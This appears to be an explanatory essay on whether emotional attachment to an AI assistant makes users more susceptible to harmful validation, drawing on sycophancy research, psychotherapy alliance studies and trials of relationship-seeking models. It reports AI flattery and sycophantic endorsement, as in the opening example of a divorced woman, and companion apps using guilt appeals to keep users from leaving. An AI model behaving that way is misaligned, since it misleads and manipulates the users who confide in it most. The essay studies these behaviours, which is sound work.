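# Does user attachment to an AI make harmful validation harder to resist?

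## What the question asks

AI assistants are programs, built on large language models, that hold conversations in ordinary language. Most people use them for work, homework or looking things up. Some also talk to them about their marriages, health and families, sometimes for months with the same assistant, and some of these people grow fond of it. Assistants also tend to agree with their users. The question is whether a person who feels attached to an assistant finds it harder to resist the assistant's approval of something false or harmful.

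In an invented case, a woman starts talking to an assistant after her divorce, and for five months she tells it about her day most evenings. The app stores her daughter's name and the dates of the custody hearings, and the assistant brings them up. One night she writes that her sister has told their cousins private details of the divorce, and that this is the third time her sister has done something like it. She is thinking of cutting her sister off for good and asks whether she should. The assistant has only her side of the story, but it replies that her hurt makes complete sense, that she has been more than patient, and that yes, she should.

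That reply does two different things. Telling her that her hurt makes sense is **emotional validation**, which means acknowledging that a person's feelings are understandable without judging her beliefs or plans. Telling her to go ahead is **endorsement**, which means telling a person that her belief, plan or conduct is right. A friend who thought the plan was terrible could still sincerely say that the hurt made sense.

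**Harmful validation** is endorsement of a belief, plan or act that is false or likely to hurt the user or someone else. Whether the assistant's yes qualifies depends on facts outside the conversation. If the sister has been passing information to an abusive ex-husband, cutting her off may be wise. If she let one thing slip at a wedding, and is the only relative who takes the daughter at weekends, the same sentence does damage. (This makes harmful validation awkward to study, because a researcher who labels a reply as harmful has to know or assume something about the lives behind it.)

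**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when that is not warranted, and a single yes cannot establish a tendency. A better test would be to have her write, on the same facts, that she is inclined to forgive her sister, and see whether the assistant now praises forgiveness. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorts sycophancy by whether the model goes along with a factual claim (the sister told everyone), an evaluation (the sister is toxic) or a feeling (rage at the sister). Warmth about feelings can therefore be sycophantic too, when it feeds the anger rather than just acknowledging it. The paper also separates sycophancy from error, since a sycophantic reply may contain no false statement. It assumes no motive, because a model's agreement, unlike a human flatterer's, comes from its training data and from objectives that favour agreement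 over accuracy.

Two more terms describe the woman rather than the reply. **Attachment** means an emotional tie to a particular AI. Its signs are distress at separation, seeking the AI out for comfort, or treating it as a friend or partner. She is attached if she misses the assistant when the service is down. **Dependence** means needing the AI in order to decide, cope or function. She is dependent if she cannot decide what to do about her sister without asking it. Either can occur without the other, since a lawyer can be unable to draft a letter without an assistant he feels nothing for, and the woman can be very fond of hers and still make up her own mind.

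Researchers do not always distinguish attachment from dependence. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, affection can make a person want to return to a conversation, while emotional dependence concerns how heavily she relies on the AI to manage distress and whether she keeps control of her use. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, some questionnaires on "AI dependence" may confound emotional with functional dependence, and others ask about strong attachment without measuring dependence at all. One paper covered in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* defines addiction to generative AI as an excessive attachment that the user finds hard to stop.

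Resisting could mean several things, and each can fail independently. The woman could notice that the reply flatters her. She could discount its agreement because it rests on only her side of the story. She could ask someone else, such as a cousin who was there. Or she could decide not to send the message to her sister, whatever she believes about who was right.

A user who notices flattery may not discount it. Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer pleased people who recognised that it was insincere. They also point out that flattery between humans often has bystanders, who can ridicule it. A private chat has none, so the woman has to seek a second opinion herself. An attached user may be the least inclined to do so, because she usually takes such questions to the assistant. That last point is a guess, but it shows why a study that measures only whether people spot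 flattery could miss most of what matters.

### Three routes that look alike

Suppose a survey shows that users who feel attached to an assistant are more confident than other users that they are right in family quarrels. At least three processes could produce that result.

Bond-building may have changed what the assistant says. The term covers anything an assistant does that encourages a tie, such as warmth, self-disclosure, shared memories or signs of personal interest. A model trained to do these things might also agree more, so that the woman gets a yes where the user of a drier model gets "have you talked to her about it?" Under this explanation, she is no easier to sway than anyone else but has received more flattery.

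Attachment may instead change what the user accepts. If two people read the same reply, the attached one may be more convinced by it. The title question is about this process.

Validation may instead create the attachment. Feeling understood and validated by a chatbot tends to make people feel close to it, according to research described in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026). Months of agreement could then leave a person both fond of the assistant and sure of herself, even if the fondness had no effect on her judgement.

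All of these could operate at once and reinforce each other, but they are worth separating because they call for different remedies. If bond-building changes the replies, developers can correct the replies and keep the warmth. If attachment changes what users accept, even a rare bad endorsement does extra harm to attached users, and a model with an acceptable average sycophancy score could still do considerable harm to the people who confide in it most.

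### Moderation

Statisticians speak of **moderation** when one factor changes the size of another factor's effect. The simplest way to write it down for this case is

J = a + bV + cA + dVA

Here J is the user's conviction of being right, say on a scale from 0 to 100. V stands for validation and equals 1 if the assistant endorses the user's position and 0 if it replies neutrally. A stands for attachment and equals 1 if the user is attached to the assistant and 0 if not. The product VA equals 1 only when an attached user receives validation.

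The term a is the conviction of an unattached user after a neutral reply, and b is what validation adds to it. The term c is the difference in conviction between attached and unattached users after a neutral reply. For an attached user, validation adds b + d, so d is the extra effect of validation on attached users. The answer to the title question is yes if d is above zero.

Some invented numbers:

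| | Neutral reply | Validating reply | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattached users | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Attached users | 53 | 62 | 9 |

Validation raises conviction by 5 points in the unattached and by 9 in the attached, so d is 9 − 5 = 4. (The other values are a = 50, b = 5 and c = 3.)

Looking at only part of the table can easily give the wrong answer. Among users who receive validation, the attached score 62 and the unattached 55, but 3 points of that 7-point gap also appear under a neutral reply. A study without the neutral column cannot separate c from d. An experiment on people who have never used the system before, however large and careful, estimates b. It includes no attached users, so it provides no direct evidence about d.

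The other two routes can also look like moderation. If bond-building makes the assistant agree more, it raises V but does not change d. Suppose V counts endorsing replies, b is 5 and d is zero. If an unattached user gets one endorsing reply in a conversation and an attached user gets two, their conviction rises by 5 and 10 respectively. A researcher who did not count the replies would probably conclude that attachment had made the second user more suggestible. If validation creates attachment, A depends on how much validation the user received in earlier months, and researchers cannot separate cause from effect with a survey taken at a single moment.

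The scale also has an upper limit, so a user who starts at 97 cannot rise by 9 points. If attached users tend to start out more certain, a measured d of zero may only mean that they reached that limit.

It is also not obvious that d should be positive. The woman may have learned over five months that her assistant always takes her side, and may discount its approval. Psychotherapists count an emotional bond as one component of the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship in which a client may come to accept unwelcome remarks, so a bond might make a person more open to correction as well as to flattery. However, there is a prediction of moderation for a related outcome, how long people stay in a conversation. Some companion apps (chatbots that companies build for ongoing emotional relationships) answer a user's goodbye with guilt appeals. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper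 Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, expects that raising a user's attachment, for instance through personalisation or mutual self-disclosure, would make these appeals more effective, because an attached user has more at stake when the AI simulates distress. This may or may not carry over to what users believe about people in their lives, such as a sister.

### Whether "attachment" is the right word

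Estimating d requires measuring A, and researchers disagree about what would count as attachment. The psychiatrist John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed attachment theory to describe infants and their caregivers. In their theory, attachment involves more than strong liking. An attached person wants to stay near the attachment figure, turns to it in distress (a "safe haven"), explores more confidently because of it (a "secure base") and suffers when separated from it.

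Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors held the existing studies to that standard in a critical narrative review for the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. As Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, they examined 12 original studies, ten peer-reviewed and two preprints, on robots as well as chatbots. They concluded that people form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. To call use an addiction, they required signs such as loss of control or continued use despite real harm. They did not consider relying on a chatbot for reassurance sufficient. The logs of the original literature search had not survived, so the team had to reconstruct its set of studies and does not present it as exhaustive. The review also leaves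 open whether better studies would show true attachment.

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) is stricter still, though it is mainly about robots. It uses Ainsworth's distinction between an affectional bond and an attachment. An affectional bond is a lasting, emotionally important tie to a particular figure whom a person wants to stay close to and hates to lose. It becomes an attachment only if the person also seeks security and comfort from that figure and uses it as a base for exploring. The woman in the example could easily have the bond, and she takes her distress to the assistant. It is unclear whether she also uses it as a secure base, because the evening conversations might give her the confidence to ring her sister or might let her avoid the call.

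They also criticise how attachment is measured. Researchers use "attachment" to mean a trait that a person already has, an attitude to a kind of device, or a relationship with one specific agent. Two questionnaires are both called the AI Attachment Scale, but their items do not group into the same underlying factors. Khan and Blagrove also warn that a stored name and a remembered history can make a system look irreplaceable to its user, so they want behavioural and physiological tests as well as self-report.

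De Freitas disagrees, arguing that users of AI companions show all four marks of attachment: they keep the app open through the day, grieve when an update changes their companion's personality, turn to it for relief from loneliness, and carry some benefits over into the rest of their lives. He concedes that the evidence is most tentative for the last mark, the secure base, which is also the one the strict camp disputes most strongly. Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, use a less strict definition of attachment to AI, as a one-way emotional bond that forms through direct interaction. They admit that the literature uses the term loosely.

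Others have turned the theory into questionnaires. In *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, Yang and Oshio (2025) first asked 56 people in China six questions about whom they turn to, such as "Who is the person you most like to spend time with?", to see whether AI filled any attachment functions. About half counted as seeking proximity to AI, which required choosing AI on only one of two questions. The researchers then built a scale that measures anxiety (needing reassurance from the AI and fearing that its responses will fall short) and avoidance (discomfort with closeness to it). Both describe a style of relating, so a high anxiety score is not quite the same as a strong tie. Yang and Oshio say it may be "hasty" to assume attachment, because an AI cannot choose to abandon anyone.

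Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, prefer the term "affective bonding" because attachment theory, though it captures important functions of the tie, was developed around human partners. One of the findings from their interviews with 52 emotionally involved users is what they call emotional realism, in which a person can experience the AI as caring while knowing that it is a program. If that is right, reminding the woman that she is talking to software may do little to help her resist.

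Researchers can study the moderation question without settling this dispute, because a tie that fails Ainsworth's test might still sway a person's judgement. Studies are hard to compare, though, because they count different things as attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), for example, the core measure of attachment is how sad users felt each week when their conversations ended, and the broader set of attachment measures includes reliance, which belongs under dependence as defined above. Comparisons also depend on the kind of product. De Freitas cites surveys in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI than to anyone except a family member, while users of ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, ranked it below every human relationship they had.

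## What psychotherapy research shows about the bond between client and therapist

Psychotherapy is probably the best-studied setting in which people confide in a helper for months, become fond of that helper and sometimes have to hear things they would rather not. Researchers have asked whether the bond helps clients get better and what it stops them from saying. Nearly all of these clients had human therapists, so applying the findings to users of an AI assistant requires inference.

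### Goals, tasks and bond

Most researchers now work from the psychologist Edward Bordin's account of the therapeutic alliance, which has three parts. Client and therapist agree on goals (what the client wants to change) and tasks (what they will do about it), and they have a bond, which covers trust, respect and the client's sense that the therapist cares.

Suppose a man is afraid of lifts and has a job offer on the twentieth floor. His goal is to take the job, and the task is to ride lifts. The bond is his trust that the therapist understands how frightening that will be and is on his side. He could like the therapist very much and still refuse to get into the lift, or he could ride lifts every day because a therapist he finds cold told him to.

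Researchers measure the alliance with questionnaires, usually by asking the client how far she agrees with a list of statements. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, quote one statement about goals, "We agree on what is important for me to work on", and one about the bond, "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare". They counted 39 different instruments in the studies they reviewed. Scores from even the well-established ones share less than half of their variance, so two studies of "the alliance" may measure rather different things.

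The bond these questionnaires measure is also milder than attachment as defined earlier. A client can trust her therapist and feel respected without missing him between sessions.

### How strongly the alliance predicts outcome

Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues pooled 295 independent samples, with more than 30,000 clients, from studies published between 1978 and 2017. The correlation between the alliance and treatment outcome was r = 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299). Only 2% of the correlations were negative. The correlation for internet therapy was almost the same (0.275, from 23 studies).

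Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that is associated with the other. Here 0.278² = 0.077, so alliance is associated with about 8% of the variance in outcome. The other 92% reflects other factors, including how ill people were at the start, events in their lives and measurement error.

If both scores follow a normal distribution, this number means that about 59 of every 100 clients with an above-average alliance will have an above-average outcome, compared with about 41 of every 100 with a below-average alliance. That difference is worthwhile across a health service, but it is little help in predicting any one client's outcome.

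### Whether the alliance causes the improvement

The correlation could arise without the alliance helping anyone. A client who sleeps better by the third week may think better of her therapist as a result, so early improvement may strengthen the alliance. A score from late in treatment would then partly measure the result it is supposed to predict. In *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020) report that an early alliance predicts 5% of the variance, somewhat below the overall 8%. The questionnaire can add to the problem. According to *Therapeutic alliance, motivation for change, and mental distress as psychological correlates*, the commonly used Helping Alliance Questionnaire may measure improvement in symptoms rather than the alliance itself.

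Another possible explanation is that people who form good relationships easily also recover easily, whoever treats them. Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024), in *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, therefore separate a "trait-like" part of the alliance, which reflects a person's general ability to form satisfying relationships, from a "state-like" part, which rises and falls during treatment.

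One remedy is to adjust for clients' characteristics at intake. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) examined such adjustments in 60 samples with 6,061 participants. Adjusting for intake characteristics lowered the correlation between alliance and outcome only from 0.25 to 0.22, according to *Psychotherapy Works* (Flückiger, Willutzki and colleagues, 2024). The measured traits are therefore unlikely to explain most of the link, but adjustment cannot account for unmeasured traits.

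A better remedy is to compare each client with herself. Suppose a client usually rates the alliance at 5 out of 7 but gives it a 6 after her third session. Researchers can then check whether she arrives at the fourth with fewer symptoms than she usually has. If she does, her general talent for getting on with people cannot explain the improvement, because she had the same talent in both weeks.

Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues made this comparison using data on the first seven sessions from 17 studies in nine countries, with 5,350 participants. Clients typically rated the alliance at the end of a session and their symptoms at the start of the next, so the order in time was clear. A better-than-usual alliance predicted fewer symptoms at the next session, and fewer symptoms predicted a better alliance, often in an upward spiral. This is good evidence that the alliance is not *only* a by-product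 of feeling better or of having an easy temperament. It doesn't quite prove that a better alliance reduces symptoms, because a medicine that starts to work in week three could improve both scores, one slightly before the other.

The finding may also not hold for every disorder. The review *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* found that the recent studies with the most frequent ratings showed no sign that the alliance influenced how much symptoms declined.

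Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful*, tried another way to isolate the alliance's causal effect. They reanalysed a trial that had randomly assigned 308 people in a first or second episode of psychosis to cognitive behavioural therapy, supportive counselling or routine care alone. Nobody can randomly assign a good alliance, so the researchers used instrumental variables, which are factors assumed to affect the outcome only through the thing under study. Here, they were combinations of the random assignment with facts recorded at the start, such as years of education and how long the psychosis had gone untreated. If that assumption holds, hidden differences between clients who form good alliances and those who form bad ones do not distort the estimate.

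The researchers then estimated what one more session of therapy did to symptoms 18 months later. With the alliance on a scale from 0 to 7, their results correspond to roughly

change in symptom score per session = 7.7 − 1.5 × alliance

A positive number means more symptoms. Each session lowered the symptom score by about 3 points at the best possible alliance and raised it by nearly 8 at the worst. On this line, sessions help only when the alliance score is above about 5.

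This is moderation, as in the equation for J, because the same therapy can do good or harm depending on the relationship between client and therapist. However, the estimate for the worst alliance is very imprecise (its interval runs from 1 to 14 points), 45% of the treated clients had no alliance score, and the straight line is an assumption of the model. The researchers also used a score for the whole alliance, so they could not tell how much of the effect was due to the bond.

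### What clients accept and what they keep to themselves

Symptom improvement doesn't show whether a client will accept an unwelcome remark. The review on obsessive-compulsive disorder is more relevant, because the main treatment asks clients to do something they dread. In exposure therapy, a woman who fears contamination might touch a door handle and then not wash her hands. In three of eight studies, the effect of the alliance on outcome was fully explained by how well clients stuck to these exposure tasks. So a good alliance seems to have helped by getting clients to do the unpleasant tasks. But this evidence is limited, because two of the three studies had overlapping samples, and the third found the effect for agreement on tasks, which a client can have without much of a bond.

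Interviews with clients are less encouraging. For *Clients' Deference in Psychotherapy* (1994), the psychologist David Rennie played 14 clients a recording of a session they had just finished and asked what they had been thinking. Deference to the therapist was one of the main themes in their answers. Clients kept quiet about their doubts over the therapist's approach for reasons such as fear of criticising the therapist or a feeling of being in the therapist's debt. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the method let clients report thoughts they had not voiced in the session. Their answers show that they had not been persuaded and still disagreed without the therapist knowing.

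Similarly, Farber, Blanchard and Love's later *Common clinical lies* describes clients as often afraid that raising a concern about the therapy will upset the balance of the relationship. One survey asked 547 clients whether they had ever lied to their therapist about any of 58 topics. Jackson, Crumb and Farber (2018), in *Therapist Dishonesty and Its Association With Levels of Clinical Experience*, report that 93% had lied or been dishonest in some way, citing Blanchard and Farber (2016). According to Refinery29's *We're Lying & Keeping Secrets From Our Therapists*, the most common topic was how bad they felt, which 54% had lied about, and 6% had lied about more than 20 topics.

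The 93% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes clients who lied only once, on any of 58 topics, and much of what people hide has nothing to do with disagreeing with the therapist. The figure also does not separate clients with strong bonds from clients with weak ones, so it cannot show that a bond causes concealment.

Zilcha-Mano and Muran count masking one's experience as a form of withdrawal, which they treat as a sign of rupture (a strain in the alliance). The client stays close to the therapist but stops speaking up for herself. If this view is right, a client who hides her doubts has a troubled alliance, even if she would give the bond the highest rating on a questionnaire.

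### Dependence on the therapist

Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2018) built a questionnaire to measure how much patients depend on their treatment (*Patients' care dependency in mental health care*). They invited 2,949 outpatients of a large Dutch institution by email and analysed the answers of 742. The final questionnaire has 18 items on three scales. Submissive dependency covers deferring to the therapist's judgement ("Actually, my therapist knows better than I do what is good for me"). Need for contact covers dread of treatment ending. Lack of perceived alternatives covers the belief that nothing and nobody else could help.

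The team had also written items about closeness, such as "My therapist really understands me", but dropped them because they seemed to describe a normal, healthy relationship. The correlations they reported for both sets of items are useful here, because they show how a bond and dependence differ in the same patients:

| Correlation with | Emotional bond | Dependence (total) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on tasks | 0.63 | 0.33 |
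| Severity of symptoms | −0.20 | 0.21 |
| Morale | 0.18 | −0.22 |
| Support from family and friends | 0.15 | −0.08 |
| Passive stance in treatment | −0.16 | 0.31 |

Closeness to the therapist and dependence on the therapist are both associated with a better alliance. This surprised the researchers, who had expected dependent patients to rate the alliance lower. The two have opposite signs in every other row. Patients who felt close to their therapist were a little healthier, in better spirits and less passive, while dependent patients were a little worse off on all of these.

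Closeness and dependence overlap considerably, with a correlation of 0.53, so it is hard to separate harmless closeness from problematic dependence. The need for contact scale is nearest to attachment in the sense used here, since it includes distress at separation. It correlates 0.51 with submissive dependency, which means that patients who dread losing their therapist also tend to let the therapist make decisions.

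Geurtzen and colleagues questioned everyone only once, so they cannot tell what causes what. Severe symptoms may make people depend on a therapist, or depending on a therapist may make them feel less capable. The researchers suggest that dependent patients may be more open to a therapist's ideas, which would give the therapist more influence and could make treatment work better. They also suggest patients may start to devalue other sources of help, much as people in a relationship devalue other possible partners. If that happened to the woman in the earlier example, she would be less likely to ask her cousin what the sister had really said. The evidence for this idea is slight so far, as patients who saw no alternative to their treatment reported only a little less support from people around them (−0.12).

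In the German study *Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)*, Glanert, Sürig and colleagues (2021) used a questionnaire to measure dependence in 100 people with depression in weeks 2, 4, 6 and 8 of an eight-week day programme. Dependence fell by a medium amount (d = 0.60). Of the questionnaire's three scales, only the lack of perceived alternatives predicted worse depression in the main analysis, and the total score narrowly missed significance. When the researchers added 75 patients from an earlier period, all three scales predicted worse depression. A second study by Geurtzen's group, in students in clinical training, had found no link between dependence and outcome. It is therefore still unclear whether dependence on a therapist does harm, but it can decline during treatment.

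### Two predictions for AI

This research supports two rival predictions about people who are attached to an assistant. One is that the bond makes unwelcome advice easier to accept. The woman would then take "have you asked your sister for her side?" better from the assistant she has talked to for five months than from a program she has just opened. The other is that the bond keeps people from voicing doubts. If she half suspected that the assistant had been too quick to condemn her sister, she would not say so, because the evening conversations matter to her and an argument would spoil them.

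To test the first, researchers would give attached and unattached users the same correction and compare how much each group changed its mind. To test the second, they would ask users, outside the chat, what they thought of a reply and compare the answers with what the users had typed in the chat.

Both predictions could be true. If trust makes advice easier to accept, it should do so whether the advice is good or bad, so a bond that makes users more open to correction should also make them more open to harmful validation. Users who suppress their doubts need not believe the assistant, since Rennie's clients kept their own opinions. But a therapist may notice a hesitation or a change in someone's face, whereas an assistant that works only in text has no reason to reconsider if the woman does not type her doubt.

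People may defer less to a machine, since it has no feelings to hurt. It is unclear how much this helps, because the users Chen and colleagues interviewed could experience an AI as caring while knowing it was a program.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A therapist's bond with a client comes with other things, including work toward a shared view of the problem and room for disagreement. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues print an exchange from the fifth session of a therapy for anxiety. The client calls the therapist the expert, who can show him the best way to get over his worries. The therapist thanks him for his trust but declines the deference, saying that the two of them need a common understanding of the problem. The client asks whether the therapist isn't going to tell him what to do, and the therapist turns to the thought diary they had planned to look at. A moment later the client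 admits that he finds the diary, his main task, silly, and the therapist takes up the objection.

That is a trained skill. The minimum standard for genuine psychotherapy in *Psychotherapy Works* includes a therapist with at least a master's degree, along with criteria such as a recognised method, a treatment manual or a stated psychological mechanism. The therapists in the German day programme also had weekly supervision, and their patients knew that treatment would end after eight weeks. (Dependence may have fallen because the end was in sight or because people were recovering. The study cannot separate the two.)

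The woman and her assistant, by contrast, never agreed on what their conversations were for, no supervisor reviews her case, and there is no last session. The missing goal probably matters most for harmful validation. If she had said in the first week that she wanted more people around her daughter, her plan to cut off the relative who takes the child at weekends would conflict with what she had asked for. Without a goal, the assistant has little basis for telling her anything other than what she wants to hear tonight.

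But therapy can also be long and involve dependence. A quarter of the Dutch outpatients had already had more than 173 sessions. Geurtzen and colleagues also cite a study in which 18% of patients and former patients felt, or had felt, highly dependent on their therapist, and they mention therapists' own "need to be needed" as a suggested cause. A developer can also build goals and an ending into a chatbot.

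### Measuring the alliance with a chatbot

CanRelax is a chatbot app for people with cancer. A character called Lumy offers weekly coaching in relaxation and mindfulness, and users set themselves practice goals every two weeks. To build a bond with users, the designers had Lumy use their nicknames, express empathy and celebrate their achievements. In *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (2026), Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues measured the working alliance of 117 users in week 4 and their distress in week 10.

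The bond had the highest average score, 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.46 for goals and 2.79 for tasks. It also had the weakest link with later distress. After adjustment for earlier distress, sex, age and expectations, the correlation between the whole alliance and later distress was −0.18, so a better alliance went with slightly less distress. The correlation was −0.20 for tasks and −0.19 for goals, but only −0.10 for the bond (interval −0.27 to 0.09).

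These users apparently felt warmly towards Lumy whether or not the app was helping them. But the study is too small to establish that the bond matters less than the tasks, because the intervals overlap almost completely. Many users also gave the bond the highest rating, which leaves little variation to correlate with other measures, and the analysis excluded another 160 users who lacked follow-up data. Lumy also follows rules rather than running on a language model, so it cannot generate a new reply endorsing, for example, a user's plan to leave her husband.

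Most studies of chatbots that run on language models have not related the alliance to outcome. *Anna vs. Judith*, a randomised comparison from June 2026, had AI deliver two quite different therapies for social anxiety. Participants reported a high alliance in the first week and a slightly higher one by the fourth, with no visible difference between the therapies. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey from September 2026, people who reported a stronger alliance used their chatbot more often, though not for longer at a time. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* notes that most of the trials it reviewed did not measure the alliance directly.

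The meaning of the scores is also uncertain. In a trial of a relationship chatbot, *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, users rated the statement "The chatbot and I were working towards mutually agreed upon goals". A user can agree with that because she stated a goal and the chatbot went along with it, which is quite different from the negotiation over the thought diary.

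Stable traits may be a bigger problem in chatbot studies than in psychotherapy research. *Psychotherapy Works* reports that therapists who build better alliances on average also get somewhat better results. However, *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* found that therapists whom clients generally rated highly had no better outcomes, while the client's own part of the rating did predict outcome. In a chatbot study, everyone usually talks to the same system, so much of the difference in how strong a bond users report probably comes from the users themselves. Researchers who find in a survey that attached users are more easily swayed would have to rule out that these users were already more easily swayed before they used the chatbot.

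## How people become attached to an assistant

Researchers can rule that out by randomly assigning people to assistants that differ in how much they encourage a bond. Each group should then have a similar share of lonely, trusting or easily swayed people, so a clear difference in attachment at the end must come from the assistants. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, mostly at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, ran two such trials with 3,534 British adults and described them in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. For the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

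### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

The researchers varied **relationship-seeking**, the degree to which a model acts as if it wants a personal relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, shows interest in the user's life and reveals more about itself over time. At the other end of the scale, a relationship-avoiding model is cold and formal.

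A written instruction can produce such behaviour, but users can easily override it. When simulated users asked for a different style ("act more like a tool") halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions moved by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues therefore used a steering vector, which changes the model's internal calculations.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers before it picks the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one of the layers:

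h′ = h + λv

Here h is what the model normally computes at that layer, v is the steering vector, and λ is a multiplier the researchers choose. At λ = 0 the model is unchanged. At λ = 1 they add the whole vector and get the warmest version in the trial, and at λ = −1 they subtract it and get the coldest.

To find v, the team had language models write thousands of pairs of replies to the same messages, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They then trained v so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the relationship-avoiding ones less likely, while subtracting it did the reverse. The team applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, and made five versions, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. When simulated users tried to override the steering, the model's style moved by less than a quarter of a point, though the team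 ran this test at λ = ±1.5, slightly outside the range in the trials. In a separate study, 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose and stayed about as coherent.

The vector also raised the model's average score on a sycophancy benchmark, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, which fits with other research on training models to be warm. People who talked to the warmer versions therefore probably got more agreement too, which may partly explain any increase in their attachment.

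Half of the participants were also randomly assigned to talk about emotional and personal matters, and the other half about UK policy. A separate random assignment gave half of the participants an AI that received summaries of their earlier conversations.

### Attachment over four weeks

Every Friday, participants rated a set of statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The table compares people who had the two relationship-seeking versions with people who had the two relationship-avoiding ones.

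| Measure | What participants rated | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.34 |
| Reliance | Wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions, and acting on its advice | +2.71 |
| Self-disclosure | Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |

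Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that an assistant's behaviour can cause attachment. But the effects are modest, and the average shift was only six points out of 100. Reliance, which counts as dependence here, moved by less than half as much.

The topic of conversation had a larger effect on reliance. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.61 points higher on it than people who discussed policy, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. The divorced woman in the earlier example talks about her family most evenings, so she might come to rely on even a fairly dry assistant.

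Separation distress rose in every group, by an average of 1.92 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may be the ordinary sadness people feel when something regular ends. Over the same period, the feeling of being understood fell by 1.70 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions, although in a friendship one would expect both to rise together.

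The AI's relationship-seeking also moved participants' ratings 14.48 points towards "friend" on a scale from "tool" to "friend". This was one of the largest effects in the trial, although the average participant still considered the AI more of a tool. Relationship-seeking raised the belief that AI really is conscious by 4.93 points. A single session had no detectable effect on that belief a month later.

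### More warmth is not always better

Attachment, enjoyment and the wish for future AI companionship were all highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human, and suggest that strong displays of emotion or claims to a past life may put users off.

Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) found something similar by a different method in *COMPANIONSIM*. They had a language model write 2,240 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most, the chatbot showed one of 13 companion-like behaviours, such as validating the user, claiming emotions or implying a romance. A control set was written without deliberately including any of these behaviours. Two groups of people, 628 in the United States and 3,646 in four countries, then rated the chatbots. In both groups, companion-like behaviour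 made people like the chatbot slightly less and made them slightly less willing to rely on it for information. The drops were larger among women and older people, at least in the American sample.

Liking and trust fell most consistently when the chatbot claimed a relationship with the user. In one example it begins an answer with "Well, my darling", which would put off many people who only wanted information. Blunt invalidation of the user also lowered liking and trust.

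These ratings may not apply to attached users, because the raters were reading somebody else's conversation, and affection can sound ridiculous to an outsider but not to the person receiving it. The comparison was also less clear than intended, since an automated judge found validation in 57% of the conversations that were not supposed to contain it. Still, both studies suggest that making an assistant as affectionate as possible is not the best way to get users attached to it.

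Ordinary assistants may already be near the level of relationship-seeking that produces the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model behaved like their own model at λ = 0.28, between the unmodified version and the peak at 0.5. If the trend continued, typical assistants may have reached or passed the peak by late 2026.

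### The goodbye test

People may say they will miss an AI only because they are asked in a questionnaire, so the researchers ended the study with a test of behaviour. They told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose either to say goodbye to their AI or to finish at once. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye were not paid for the extra time.

In all, 44% chose to say goodbye. Their average separation distress was 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left, so the questionnaire does seem to measure something that affects behaviour. The odds of a goodbye were also about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session, which makes mere politeness an unlikely explanation for all of it. (The researchers did not assign people at random to the month or the single session, so other differences between the two groups could contribute.)

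The test gives less support to the idea that warmth causes attachment. People said goodbye most often to the moderately warm version, but a fair number also said goodbye to the coldest, so the overall difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was not statistically significant. Some people may have been hoping for a kinder ending, since 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

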